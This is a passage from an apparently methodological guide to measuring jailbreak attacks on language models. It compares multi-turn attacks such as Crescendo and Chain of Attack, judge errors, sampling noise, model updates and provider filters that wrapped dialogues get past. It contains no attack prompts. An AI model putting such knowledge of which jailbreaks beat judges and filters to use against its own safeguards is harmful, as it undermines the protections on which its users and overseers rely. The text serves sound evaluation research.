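| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
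| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo with its own judge and a large budget, but does worse than Crescendo with three judges and a small budget. The smaller budget alone lowers its score by 35.2 points and the stricter judging alone lowers it by about 60, but together they lower it by about 70, so the separate losses can't be treated as shares of the total, as with the components of a wrapper.

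Foot-in-the-Door hardly depends on the search budget, but its success rate on GPT-4o falls from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges have to agree. Most of its apparent strength seems to come from a lenient judge. On the same model, ActorBreaker's success rate falls more with the smaller budget (34 points) than with the stricter judging (21 points).

These results are good evidence that budgets and judges can reverse a ranking, but the individual figures are harder to interpret. The small budget restricts several things at once. Under it, for example, Chain of Attack had only one planned conversation instead of three to choose from, and could try fewer rewordings. The 35-point loss is the combined effect of all these changes.

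The stricter scoring has its own problems. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, and requiring them to agree discards a true success if any one of them misses it. Also, if an attack stops as soon as its own lenient judge reports a success, it may never get the fuller answer that the other judges require, so some of the fall from 86.8% to 17.6% could come from stopping too early.

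Even so, the judge's leniency is probably the main cause. Under the small budget, Foot-in-the-Door had fewer than half as many successes when scored by Chain of Attack's judge as when scored by its own, although the two judges gave similar results on the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge built for one attack may be overfitted to it.

#### Swapping one module at a time

Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of these attacks matter. They divided each attack into five modules: a judge, an overall strategy, a prompt writer, a method for repairing failed prompts, and a controller that decides whether to continue, retry or stop. Starting with Crescendo, they replaced its prompt writer with the one from each of the other attacks, keeping the judge and budget fixed, and the attack succeeded much less often. They then swapped the repair method and the controller, keeping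 the best version found so far, and these swaps made less difference.

If only the prompt writer changes, that change caused any reliable drop in success. But the result applies to an attack that otherwise uses Crescendo's modules, and the rival prompt writers were designed to work with different ones. This design therefore favours the attack it starts from, and interactions between modules could change the result, as they could when one component is removed from a full wrapper.

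The swaps also changed more than one thing. The researchers simplified several modules to make them fit together, for instance by limiting the rival prompt writers to a single plan. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each prompt in response to the target model's last reply, while the other three plan their prompts in advance, so the advantage of Crescendo's prompt writer may come from adapting to replies rather than from writing better prompts. GPT-4o was the only target model in this part of the study.

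A full factorial design would be manageable for two attacks at a time, because taking the prompt writer, repair method and controller from either attack gives only eight combinations. Testing all eight would show whether the better prompt writer stays better with the other attack's controller. To check their analysis, Zhang and colleagues combined modules that had done well, and the combined attack beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 target models. This result supports using their ranking to make predictions, but it doesn't show how much each module contributed.

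They also compared two ways of using repeated runs. One used a different planned strategy in each run, and the other used the same strategy every time and relied on random variation in the wording. Both had similar success rates. A study that tested only the first might have credited the variety of strategies with gains that repetition alone can produce.

### How a judge can create an effect

Let a be the true success rate, meaning the share of responses that really do what the researchers define as success. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the failures that it also marks as successes. True successes contribute TPR × a to the reported rate, and failures contribute FPR × (1 − a), so the expected one-shot rate is

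E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Now suppose a role-play wrapper does nothing, and the true success rate is 30% with or without it. The judge recognises 90% of true successes in both arms. It wrongly flags 5% of the failures in the control arm and 20% of those in the role-play arm, perhaps because stories about criminals sound harmful even when they contain nothing useful. The reported rates are then

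Control: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%

Role-play: 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 41.0%

The judge has created an effect of 10.5 points. Running more requests would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Errors do much less damage when they are the same in both arms. Subtracting one version of the formula from the other gives

Expected difference = (TPR − FPR) × (true difference)

A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both arms would shrink a true effect of 20 points to 14. It couldn't create an effect where there was none, or reverse one, as long as its true positive rate was higher than its false positive rate.

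A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make equal success rates look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on the two systems, it reports average success rates of 60% and 46%.

#### A translation attack that mostly got translations

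Nguyen and colleagues found that the judging method changed the ranking of an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Their crudest method, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. By that rule, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases and ranked first of eight, but according to the rubric-based judge, it succeeded in only 4 and ranked last.

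Reading the 50 final responses from one model showed that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these as successes because they contained no refusal. In these cases, the wrapper had changed how the model interpreted the task but had not made it comply with the request.

Keyword matching also does badly in more ordinary cases. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two judges, keyword matching and GPT-4, with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 responses. Keyword matching had a false positive rate of 53.2%, against 4.8% for GPT-4. Both missed 13.2% of the true successes.

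#### False positives over many attempts

Even a small false positive rate can greatly inflate ASR when the judge scores many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses as successes, and its errors are independent, then 50 failed responses have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false success. An attack with 50 attempts could therefore have a measured ASR of nearly 40% without a single real success, compared with 1% for a direct request sent once.

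With true successes included as well, the chance that the judge flags any one response is

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

and the reported best-of-k rate for a request is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The choice of judge therefore matters more as k grows. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), one judge classified 4.4% of 12 million responses from a small Qwen model as unsafe, and another classified 0.3% of the same responses as unsafe. If every prompt had these average rates, the best-of-50 rate would be 89% according to the first judge and 14% according to the second.

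The same effect appears in real data from the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which repeated direct requests. The best-of-100 rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the rubric-based judge. Some responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

A matched resampling baseline helps because false positives build up in it too. But the wrapper may change the false positive rate, as the translation attack did, and then comparing against the baseline won't remove the error.

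### How accurate the judges are

Three studies from 2026 compare judges with human labels, and they appear to disagree.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested HarmBench's classifier and three small general-purpose models given short instructions for judging. The test used 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set for that classifier, each labelled by three people. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real, and recall is the true positive rate. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the success rate each judge would report.

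| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The success rate for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four judges but misses more than four fifths of the true successes, so precision alone is a poor guide. The classifier had an advantage because it was tested on familiar material. The other three judges were small models, and Gao didn't tune the instructions given to them, so their low recall shouldn't count as evidence against larger models with better instructions.

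*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the six methods need a general-purpose model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would reflect the methods rather than the models. The first set has 400 responses from four target models, including refusals. The second has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and excludes refusals.

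On the first set, the best method, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. It splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT, a rubric that scores refusal and quality separately, reached 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3%. These three were also the best on the second set.

High accuracy is easier to achieve on the second set than it sounds, because only 73 of its 330 responses are successes. A judge that always answered "failure" would be 78% accurate. The method from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it labelled as successes were successes. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 85 responses, of which 30 were failures, and missed 18 true successes. Because these errors partly cancel, it would report a success rate of 26% when the true rate is 22%. A judge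 can therefore get the overall rate nearly right while misjudging many individual responses, and a new wrapper that changed the mix of responses could stop the errors from cancelling.

#### The coin flip

The third study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), reaches a much bleaker conclusion. The study uses 6,642 human labels for four open-weight models' responses to repeated direct requests and four kinds of attack. In a balanced subset, where half of the responses for each pair of model and attack were harmful, four widely used judges often did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 27B's. Changing the score at which a judge reports harm didn't solve the problem.

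The same classifier was right 88% of the time in one study and about half the time in another, probably largely because of how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. To save labelling effort, they had people label only those that an automatic version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, and kept the failed jailbreaks that one judge had already misclassified. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, other judges will misclassify these responses too.

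The coin-flip result therefore applies to responses that one judge has already flagged, and doesn't measure these judges' accuracy on everything a model writes. It is still a serious problem for jailbreak research, because flagged responses make up an ASR. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful, although the percentages printed next to those counts are reversed.

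Selection can't be the whole explanation, since Mu's second set also left out refusals and the classifier still did well on it. The target models, attacks and labelling rules differed too. It makes more sense to think of a judge's accuracy as specific to a certain kind of response.

Schwinn and colleagues found evidence for this in their own data, where the judges' accuracy varied with the combination of attack and target model. When they corrected for precision, an attack that draws up to 10,000 responses per request went from the highest success rate to the lowest in one comparison. Agreement between judges was also a poor sign of correctness. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

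#### Errors that follow the model or the reply

Judges can also make one target model look safer than another. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares judges with human labels on five target models. Llama Guard agreed with the human labels 92.6% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 77.2% of the time on DeepSeek-7B. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.83 on the first and only 0.15 on the second. Showing that the same wrapper works better on one of these models than on the other would require human labels for both.

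Response length may also affect the measured ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that HarmBench reported lower success rates when target models wrote longer responses. Adding text to the end of a harmful response doesn't normally make it harmless, so they suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length. If so, an instruction to answer briefly could raise the measured ASR without making the model more compliant.

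Gao also found that adding harmless text around an unchanged harmful response often changed the prompted judges' verdicts. This can confound experiments on framing, because prompts with a fictional or educational wrapper tend to produce replies with the same framing.

### Measuring and correcting the errors

The formula for the reported rate can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

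For the role-play example, this gives (0.410 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 30%, and for the control, (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 30%. The false effect disappears only because the correction uses each arm's own error rates. Using the control arm's error rates for both would leave an apparent effect of more than 12 points.

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. On Gao's data, this lowers the HarmBench classifier's figure from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the figure only from 8% to just under 8% because, as Gao notes, the correction doesn't account for successes the judge missed.

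Precision also depends on how common true successes are. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 has a precision of 89% when the true success rate is 30%, but 27% when the true rate is 2%. Direct requests often have very low success rates, so applying the attack arm's precision to them would leave most of their false positives in the success count and understate the attack's advantage.

To estimate these error rates, researchers need human labels for responses from every arm, including those that the judge marked as failures. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only the responses that the judge marked as successes, which gives the judge's precision but not the number of successes it missed. Labelling a random sample of marked successes and a random sample of marked failures from each arm is enough, provided that the analysis accounts for how many of each there were.

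The samples can't be very small. In the role-play arm, a random sample of 100 failures would leave a standard error of 4 points on the false positive rate of 20%. That error carries over almost fully to the corrected success rate, so a real effect of 5 points could easily be missed. When there are too few labels for a correction, researchers can still report bounds, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for the role-play components.

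It is best to check the whole procedure behind a best-of-k result, including how it picks the response to judge. A judge that is reliable on randomly chosen responses may be much less reliable on the one response out of 100 that it scored highest. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it less likely that a request counts as a success because of one false positive.

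#### Blinding and separate judges

People who label responses shouldn't know which arm each response came from, since someone who expects the persona to work may count borderline answers as successes. Showing them only the plain request with each response, and shuffling the order of the responses, prevents the most obvious bias. Schwinn and colleagues showed labellers the original request without the attack's changes. But a reply in a pirate's voice reveals the persona, so blinding will often be incomplete. Having several people label each response and reporting how often they disagree at least shows how much such bias could affect the labels.

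The judge that produces the final score should be different from the one that guides the attack. If an attack is revised until a particular judge scores it as a success, it will tend to exploit that judge's mistakes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a fast scorer during the search, then counts a success only if at least four of five judges from different companies agree. This is better than using one judge for both jobs, but judges from different companies can still make the same mistake, so a panel doesn't replace human labels.

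### Deciding what counts as success

Judges sometimes disagree because they define success differently. Among the methods that Mu compared, JailbreakRadar accepts an answer that provides any of the requested information, even if it is incomplete or fictional, while JailMeter requires a reasonably complete answer. A vague outline could therefore be a success under one and a failure under the other without either being in error. Human labels don't resolve such disagreements, because the labellers also need a rule. Those in the study by Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work.

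The definition also matters for causal claims because refusals can fall without an increase in useful harmful content, as in the padding experiments. If a persona replaces refusals with vague stories, counting non-refusals would show a large effect, but counting useful harmful content might show none.

Graded scores keep the two outcomes apart. StrongREJECT asks whether the response is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with specificity s and convincingness c each rated from 1 to 5, the score is

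Score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, as does a completely vague and unconvincing answer. A fully specific and convincing answer scores 1, but it can still be wrong, so even a score of 1 doesn't mean the response would help anyone do harm.

Averaging the scores loses some of this detail. An arm in which half of the responses score 1 and the rest score 0 has the same average as an arm in which every response scores 0.5. With a threshold just above 0.5, however, the first arm's ASR is 50% and the second's is 0%. Reporting the share of responses in each arm that refuse, the share that answer without giving useful harmful content, and the share that give it is more informative. A reader can then see whether the wrapper moved responses from refusals to harmless answers or to harmful ones.

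## Repeated runs, sample size and model versions

Suppose an experiment gives both arms the same budget, uses an accurate judge and finds that a persona raises the success rate by 12 points. A second run might give 5 or 19. The runs could differ in the responses the model produces, the requests (if the researcher drew new ones), the wording of the persona, the judge's verdicts on borderline answers, or the deployed model itself. Sending the same prompts again reveals only some of this variation.

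### Running the same prompt again

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 direct requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A seed is the number that starts the random choice of words, so a new seed normally gives a new response. A judge model labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

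At temperature 0, 7.8% of requests received more than one label across their five runs, averaged over the four models. At temperature 1.0, this flip rate was 19.4%. Larsen also estimated that a single run on Llama 3.1 8B misclassified about 7.6% of requests, compared with the majority label over all 20 runs, pooled across the four temperatures. With the temperature fixed and the majority of five runs as the standard, the error was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at 1.0.

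An ASR from a single run is off by less than 7.6 points, though, because the errors partly cancel over 876 requests. Some requests that the model usually refuses will succeed by luck, and some that usually succeed will fail by luck. These errors matter more for claims about individual requests, such as how many succeed only with the persona. The majority label is also crude, because it counts a request that succeeds in 9 out of 20 runs as a refusal. The success rate of 9 out of 20 is better for estimating a causal effect.

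How much results vary between runs depends on the requests. In Larsen's data, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Researchers testing borderline requests, as in the persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues, should expect more flips than the averages for Larsen's full dataset. The flip rate also depends on the scoring rule. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests flipped under the three-way labels, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal.

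### Why temperature 0 is not fully deterministic

The same prompt can produce different responses even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. That order can change with the hardware and with the other users' requests that the server processes in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then continues from a different token.

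Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks, and the probabilities of the first token fluctuated throughout (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). In Larsen's runs at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The judge also adds noise. Qwen2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge still assigned mixed labels to 9 of those requests. If it was equally inconsistent on the rest, it alone would have produced mixed labels for about 51 of the 876 requests, more than half of the 81 flips Larsen recorded for this model at temperature 0. For Llama, the judge assigned mixed labels to only 1 of 643 such requests.

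Setting the temperature to 0 is a bad way to reduce noise, even when it does reduce it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that it changes the quantity being measured. Suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses. A persona that raises the chance of compliance from 10% to 40% at temperature 1.0 will seem to have no effect at temperature 0, because refusal is still the more likely option. A persona that raises the chance from 45% to 55% will seem to turn certain refusal into certain compliance.

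*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that most research on attacks still used this setting, although deployed chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. It is better to test at the temperature people use in practice and average over several runs.

### More requests or more replicates

For an experiment with n items and r replicates per item in each arm, the standard error of the average effect is

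SE = √{[s² + 2p(1 − p)/r] / n}

Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects across items, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single response to an item, averaged over the items. The factor of 2 accounts for sampling noise in both arms. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and about equally noisy in both arms.

In this example, s = 0.30 and p(1 − p) = 0.24, which is the variance when the model complies with a request 40% or 60% of the time.

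| Items | Replicates per arm | Responses in both arms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 4.8 points |
| 60 | 100 | 12,000 | 4.0 points |
| 240 | 1 | 480 | 4.9 points |
| 240 | 10 | 4,800 | 2.4 points |

The first ten replicates halve the standard error, but the next ninety hardly reduce it. With 60 items it can't go below 3.9 points, because replicates don't reduce the variation between requests. Running 240 items once gives almost the same precision as running 60 items ten times, with 40% of the responses. For a fixed number of responses, the formula always gives the smallest standard error when each item is run once. Replicates are still useful when suitable requests are scarce, when each one needs a handwritten benign counterpart, or when the researcher wants to measure the effect on individual requests.

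Kaplan (2026) explains in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the smallest effect a study will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. That is 13 points for 60 items with ten replicates, and about 7 points for 240 items. Detecting a 5-point effect would take roughly 430 items. To test whether fine-tuning had changed a model's refusals, Kaplan ran 35 HarmBench requests twice each, and calculated that this could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points. If an ablation on 35 requests shows no significant effect from a component, it could still matter a great deal.

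#### When replicates matter more

The advice to add items depends on s, which researchers rarely report. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming. When both models answered the same questions, the noise from sampling responses was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison between two training runs that started from the same model, the sampling noise was about six times as large. Averaging over repeated responses to each question therefore made the comparisons much more precise.

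This is consistent with the formula. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so the difference between the models varies little from question to question and s is small. With s = 0.10 in the example above, going from 10 to 100 replicates on 60 items would cut the standard error from 3.1 to 1.6 points. s could easily be larger for a wrapper, which may help with some requests and provoke refusals on others, but its value can't be assumed.

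A pilot with at least two replicates can estimate it. The researcher calculates the difference between the arms for each item, takes the variance of those differences and subtracts the part due to sampling:

s² = Var(observed differences) − 2p(1 − p)/r

If the observed variance with ten replicates is 0.138, subtracting 0.048 leaves 0.09, so s is 0.30.

#### Which requests the result is about

Whether s belongs in the standard error depends on what is being estimated. For a claim about only the 60 requests in the study, differences between them aren't a source of error, and ten replicates give a standard error of 2.8 points. For a claim about requests of that kind in general, those differences count, and the standard error is 4.8 points.

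The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the same distinction in AI 800-3, its February 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation. NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that give each question its own difficulty and separate the variation between questions from the variation within them. In a jailbreak experiment, such a model would predict compliance from the experimental arm and let both the baseline and the effect vary by request. It needs more assumptions than simple averages but can give tighter estimates.

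A second NIST document, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests more broadly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST presented it as a draft for public comment in January 2026. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalising results beyond what the test covers. Neither document is specifically about jailbreaks.

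### Resampling whole items

A common mistake is to treat ten responses to each of 60 requests as 600 independent observations per arm. In the example, that would give a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 4.8 for a claim about requests in general. Ten responses to one request provide much less information about other requests than one response to each of ten requests.

Resampling whole items, a version of the bootstrap, avoids this. The researcher draws 60 items at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and keeps every response to each chosen item in both arms. The researcher then computes the average effect in this new sample. Repeating this 10,000 times gives a range of effects, and the middle 95% of them forms the confidence interval. Keeping both arms together preserves the pairing, which removes the noise caused by some requests being easier than others in both arms.

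Closely related requests should also count as one group in the error estimate. Two of Kaplan's test sets contained six paraphrases of each question, so Kaplan resampled by question, keeping each question's paraphrases together. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. The same concern applies to a jailbreak test set with twelve slightly different requests for phishing emails.

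Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual formulas understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The bootstrap can also understate it. If none of 60 direct requests succeeds, every resample also contains no successes, so the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate could be about 5%.

### Wording, judges and set-up

The standard errors so far apply to one wording of the persona. A claim about personas in general needs another term, because other wordings would have other effects. If w is the standard deviation of the true effects across wordings, and the researcher tries m pairs of wordings on every item with r replicates each, then roughly

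SE = √{[s² + 2p(1 − p)/(mr)] / n + w²/m}

(This ignores the possibility that certain wordings suit certain requests.) Suppose w is 10 points. With 60 items and one wording run ten times, the standard error rises from 4.8 to 11.1 points. Quadrupling the number of items only lowers it to 10.3. Keeping 60 items but running ten wordings once each lowers it to 5.7, with the same number of responses as the original design. Once an experiment has enough items, it is usually better to use extra runs to test new wordings than to repeat an old one.

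Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that ignoring a source of variation like this can make confidence intervals too narrow. In a simulation based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the usual 95% intervals were calculated from one judge model and one wording of its instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Coverage was worse than with 100 comparisons because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the result for that particular judge and wording.

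Messing also broke down the sources of error in a safety test of 141 responses. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between a judge's repeated verdicts on the same response accounted for less than 0.5%. The responses were fixed, so this last figure doesn't measure how much the target model varies from run to run.

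Kaplan found that the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, which seems to contradict Messing. But Kaplan compared two versions of a model using the same judge, and measured how often that judge contradicted itself. A judge that is equally lenient in both arms distorts this kind of comparison much less than it distorts the overall score, which Messing studied. Kaplan's small figure also doesn't rule out errors that differ between arms, because a judge can be perfectly consistent and still misread every role-play reply.

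Small technical choices can matter as much as wording. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as the numerical precision and the template that marks where each turn begins. In one set-up, removing the system message lowered the ASR from 77% to 47%. That attack searches for text that works on a particular configuration, so other attacks may be less sensitive to these choices. Still, a difference this large is a reason to use the same system message in both arms, which the first part of the role-play study didn't do for its direct and wrapped prompts.

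### Testing many things and keeping the best

A factorial experiment on three components estimates seven effects per model: three main effects, three interactions between pairs and one among all three. On four models, that makes 28 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95²⁸ = 76%

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here 28, which gives about 0.0018. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next smallest with 0.05/27 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Another option is to name one main comparison in advance and label the rest exploratory. A correction matters most when only a few of many tests are significant. In the persuasion experiment, 19 of 21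 combinations were significant, where chance alone would produce about one.

#### The best of many attacks

When a researcher tests several attacks and picks the most successful, its measured ASR tends to be too high, and correcting p-values doesn't fix this. If 20 wrappers each have a 40% chance of success on every request, and each is tested on 60 requests with one response per request, the standard error of each ASR is 6.3 points. The highest of the 20 ASRs will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the top wrapper will seem to have an ASR of about 52%, although it is no better than the others.

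Suppose the researcher removes a useless sentence from the winning attack and runs the shortened version on the same requests. Its ASR will be about 40%, down from the original 52%, so the sentence will seem to have contributed 12 points. Any other removal would look equally important. The researcher therefore has to rerun the full attack alongside its ablations and leave the score that got it chosen out of the comparison.

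Retesting the winning wrapper with new responses to the same requests would remove the luck of sampling, but not all of the bias. Wrappers suit some requests better than others, so the winner may have scored highest because of the mix of requests in the test set. Retesting it on new requests addresses both problems. If the choice depended on one judge's scores, the retest also needs human labels or a different judge.

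In the fine-tuning study, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run, then took the precaution of writing new questions for the main experiment, which covered the two that shifted most. For one of the two, the effect shrank from about 18 points to 12. The preliminary estimate came from so few questions that its interval ran from about 7 to 30, so chance could explain the drop. But choosing the behaviours that shifted most makes a drop more likely than a rise.

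The same bias arises when researchers choose requests by their results. If they keep only those that failed once as direct requests, some will succeed on a second try without any wrapper. An arm that sends the direct requests again shows how many. Kaplan's "null test" is a more general check that runs the same arm twice, so the difference should be zero. Across 40 arms, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points on one set of questions, and the 95% interval excluded zero for two arms, the number expected by chance.

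### When the model changes

A model's name in an API may refer to a fixed snapshot or to whichever version the provider currently recommends. In the second case, the model can change during an experiment. Kaplan cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one name of the second kind, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

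A snapshot reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers, some for more than four months. Every hour they sent a one-letter prompt, asked for a single token and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They flagged a change when the average probabilities shifted sharply from one day to the next. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by outside companies, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a three-month experiment on an average endpoint would have about a one in five chance of including a change.

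No provider confirmed the details of any change. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and it doesn't show whether refusals changed. Its results are still a good reason to run open-weight models on one's own machines, where the weights and software stay fixed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that some hosts may secretly substitute a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that even honest hosts may apply undocumented default system messages and sampling settings.

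Researchers should also record the settings they control. One of Kaplan's fine-tuned models was about as well behaved as its comparison model when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often on questions about self-interest. Someone who recorded only the model's name could mistake a change in this setting for a change in the model.

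#### Filters in front of the model

Some providers also run a separate filter that can block a prompt before the model sees it, or stop a response on its way to the user. The provider can update this filter without touching the snapshot. If the filter blocks a prompt with probability b, and the model complies with probability c when a prompt gets through, then

Observed compliance = (1 − b) × c

A wrapper can raise compliance by getting past the filter, persuading the model, or both. For the stepwise dialogues on GPT-5.6 Sol, getting past the filter was enough to explain the rise. Among prompts that reached the model, compliance was 79% for both the direct requests (44 of 56) and the dialogues (59 of 75). The direct requests that got through may have been milder than the blocked ones, so the dialogues may still have affected the model. To make this comparison, researchers should record blocks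 separately from refusals, using the error codes or stop reasons that the API returns.

#### Testing whether an update changed the mechanism

Suppose a role-play attack's ASR falls from 60% on an old version of a model to 30% on a new one, while the ASR of the same prompts without the persona falls from 40% to 10%. The persona adds 20 points on both versions, so the attack's ASR fell because the new model refuses more in general, not because the developer fixed the weakness to role-play. Such general shifts are common. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more.

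To test whether the persona's effect changed, researchers need every arm on both versions. The quantity of interest is the arm-by-version interaction:

Interaction = [p_new(A) − p_new(B)] − [p_old(A) − p_old(B)]

Here A is the arm with the persona and B is the arm without it. In the example, the interaction is zero in percentage points, but the persona multiplies the odds of compliance by 2.25 on the old version and 3.9 on the new one, so its effect has grown on the odds scale. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results. A significant effect on one version and a non-significant one on the other don't show that the effect changed, since two nearly equal effects can fall on either side of the threshold. The interaction test also applies to differences between model families, such as the opposite effects Jordan found.

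The runs should be interleaved and close together in time. For each request, a script can send the four combinations of arm and version in random order, so that a change in the servers, the filter or the judge affects them about equally. If the old version ran in March and the new one in May, the effect of any such change could not be separated from the effect of the update. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, and included that model in every session as a control.

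Interactions also need more data than simple effects, because the estimate combines four noisy rates instead of two. If the change in the persona's effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.30, then 60 items with ten replicates give a standard error of 5.6 points. The study could then reliably detect only changes of about 16 points or more, compared with about 8 points if it used 240 items.

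Providers eventually withdraw old snapshots, and then nobody can run the old arms again. Researchers who expect to study an update should therefore run all the arms, including the controls, while both versions are available, and save every response. A later team can rescore saved responses with a new judge, but it can't run a missing control on a withdrawn snapshot.

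## Interventions inside the model

A researcher who runs an open-weight model themselves can record the numbers it computes while producing each word, and change some of them while keeping the prompt the same. Prompt experiments show which text matters, but not how the model processes it. For example, a role-play scenario might stop the model from detecting that a request is harmful, or it might leave that detection intact but weaken its effect on the reply. Editing the model's internal computations can help distinguish these two explanations.

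### Hidden states, probes and edits

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B) that reflects the token and the text before it. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the average point for harmless requests from the average point for harmful ones gives a direction along which the two kinds of request tend to differ.

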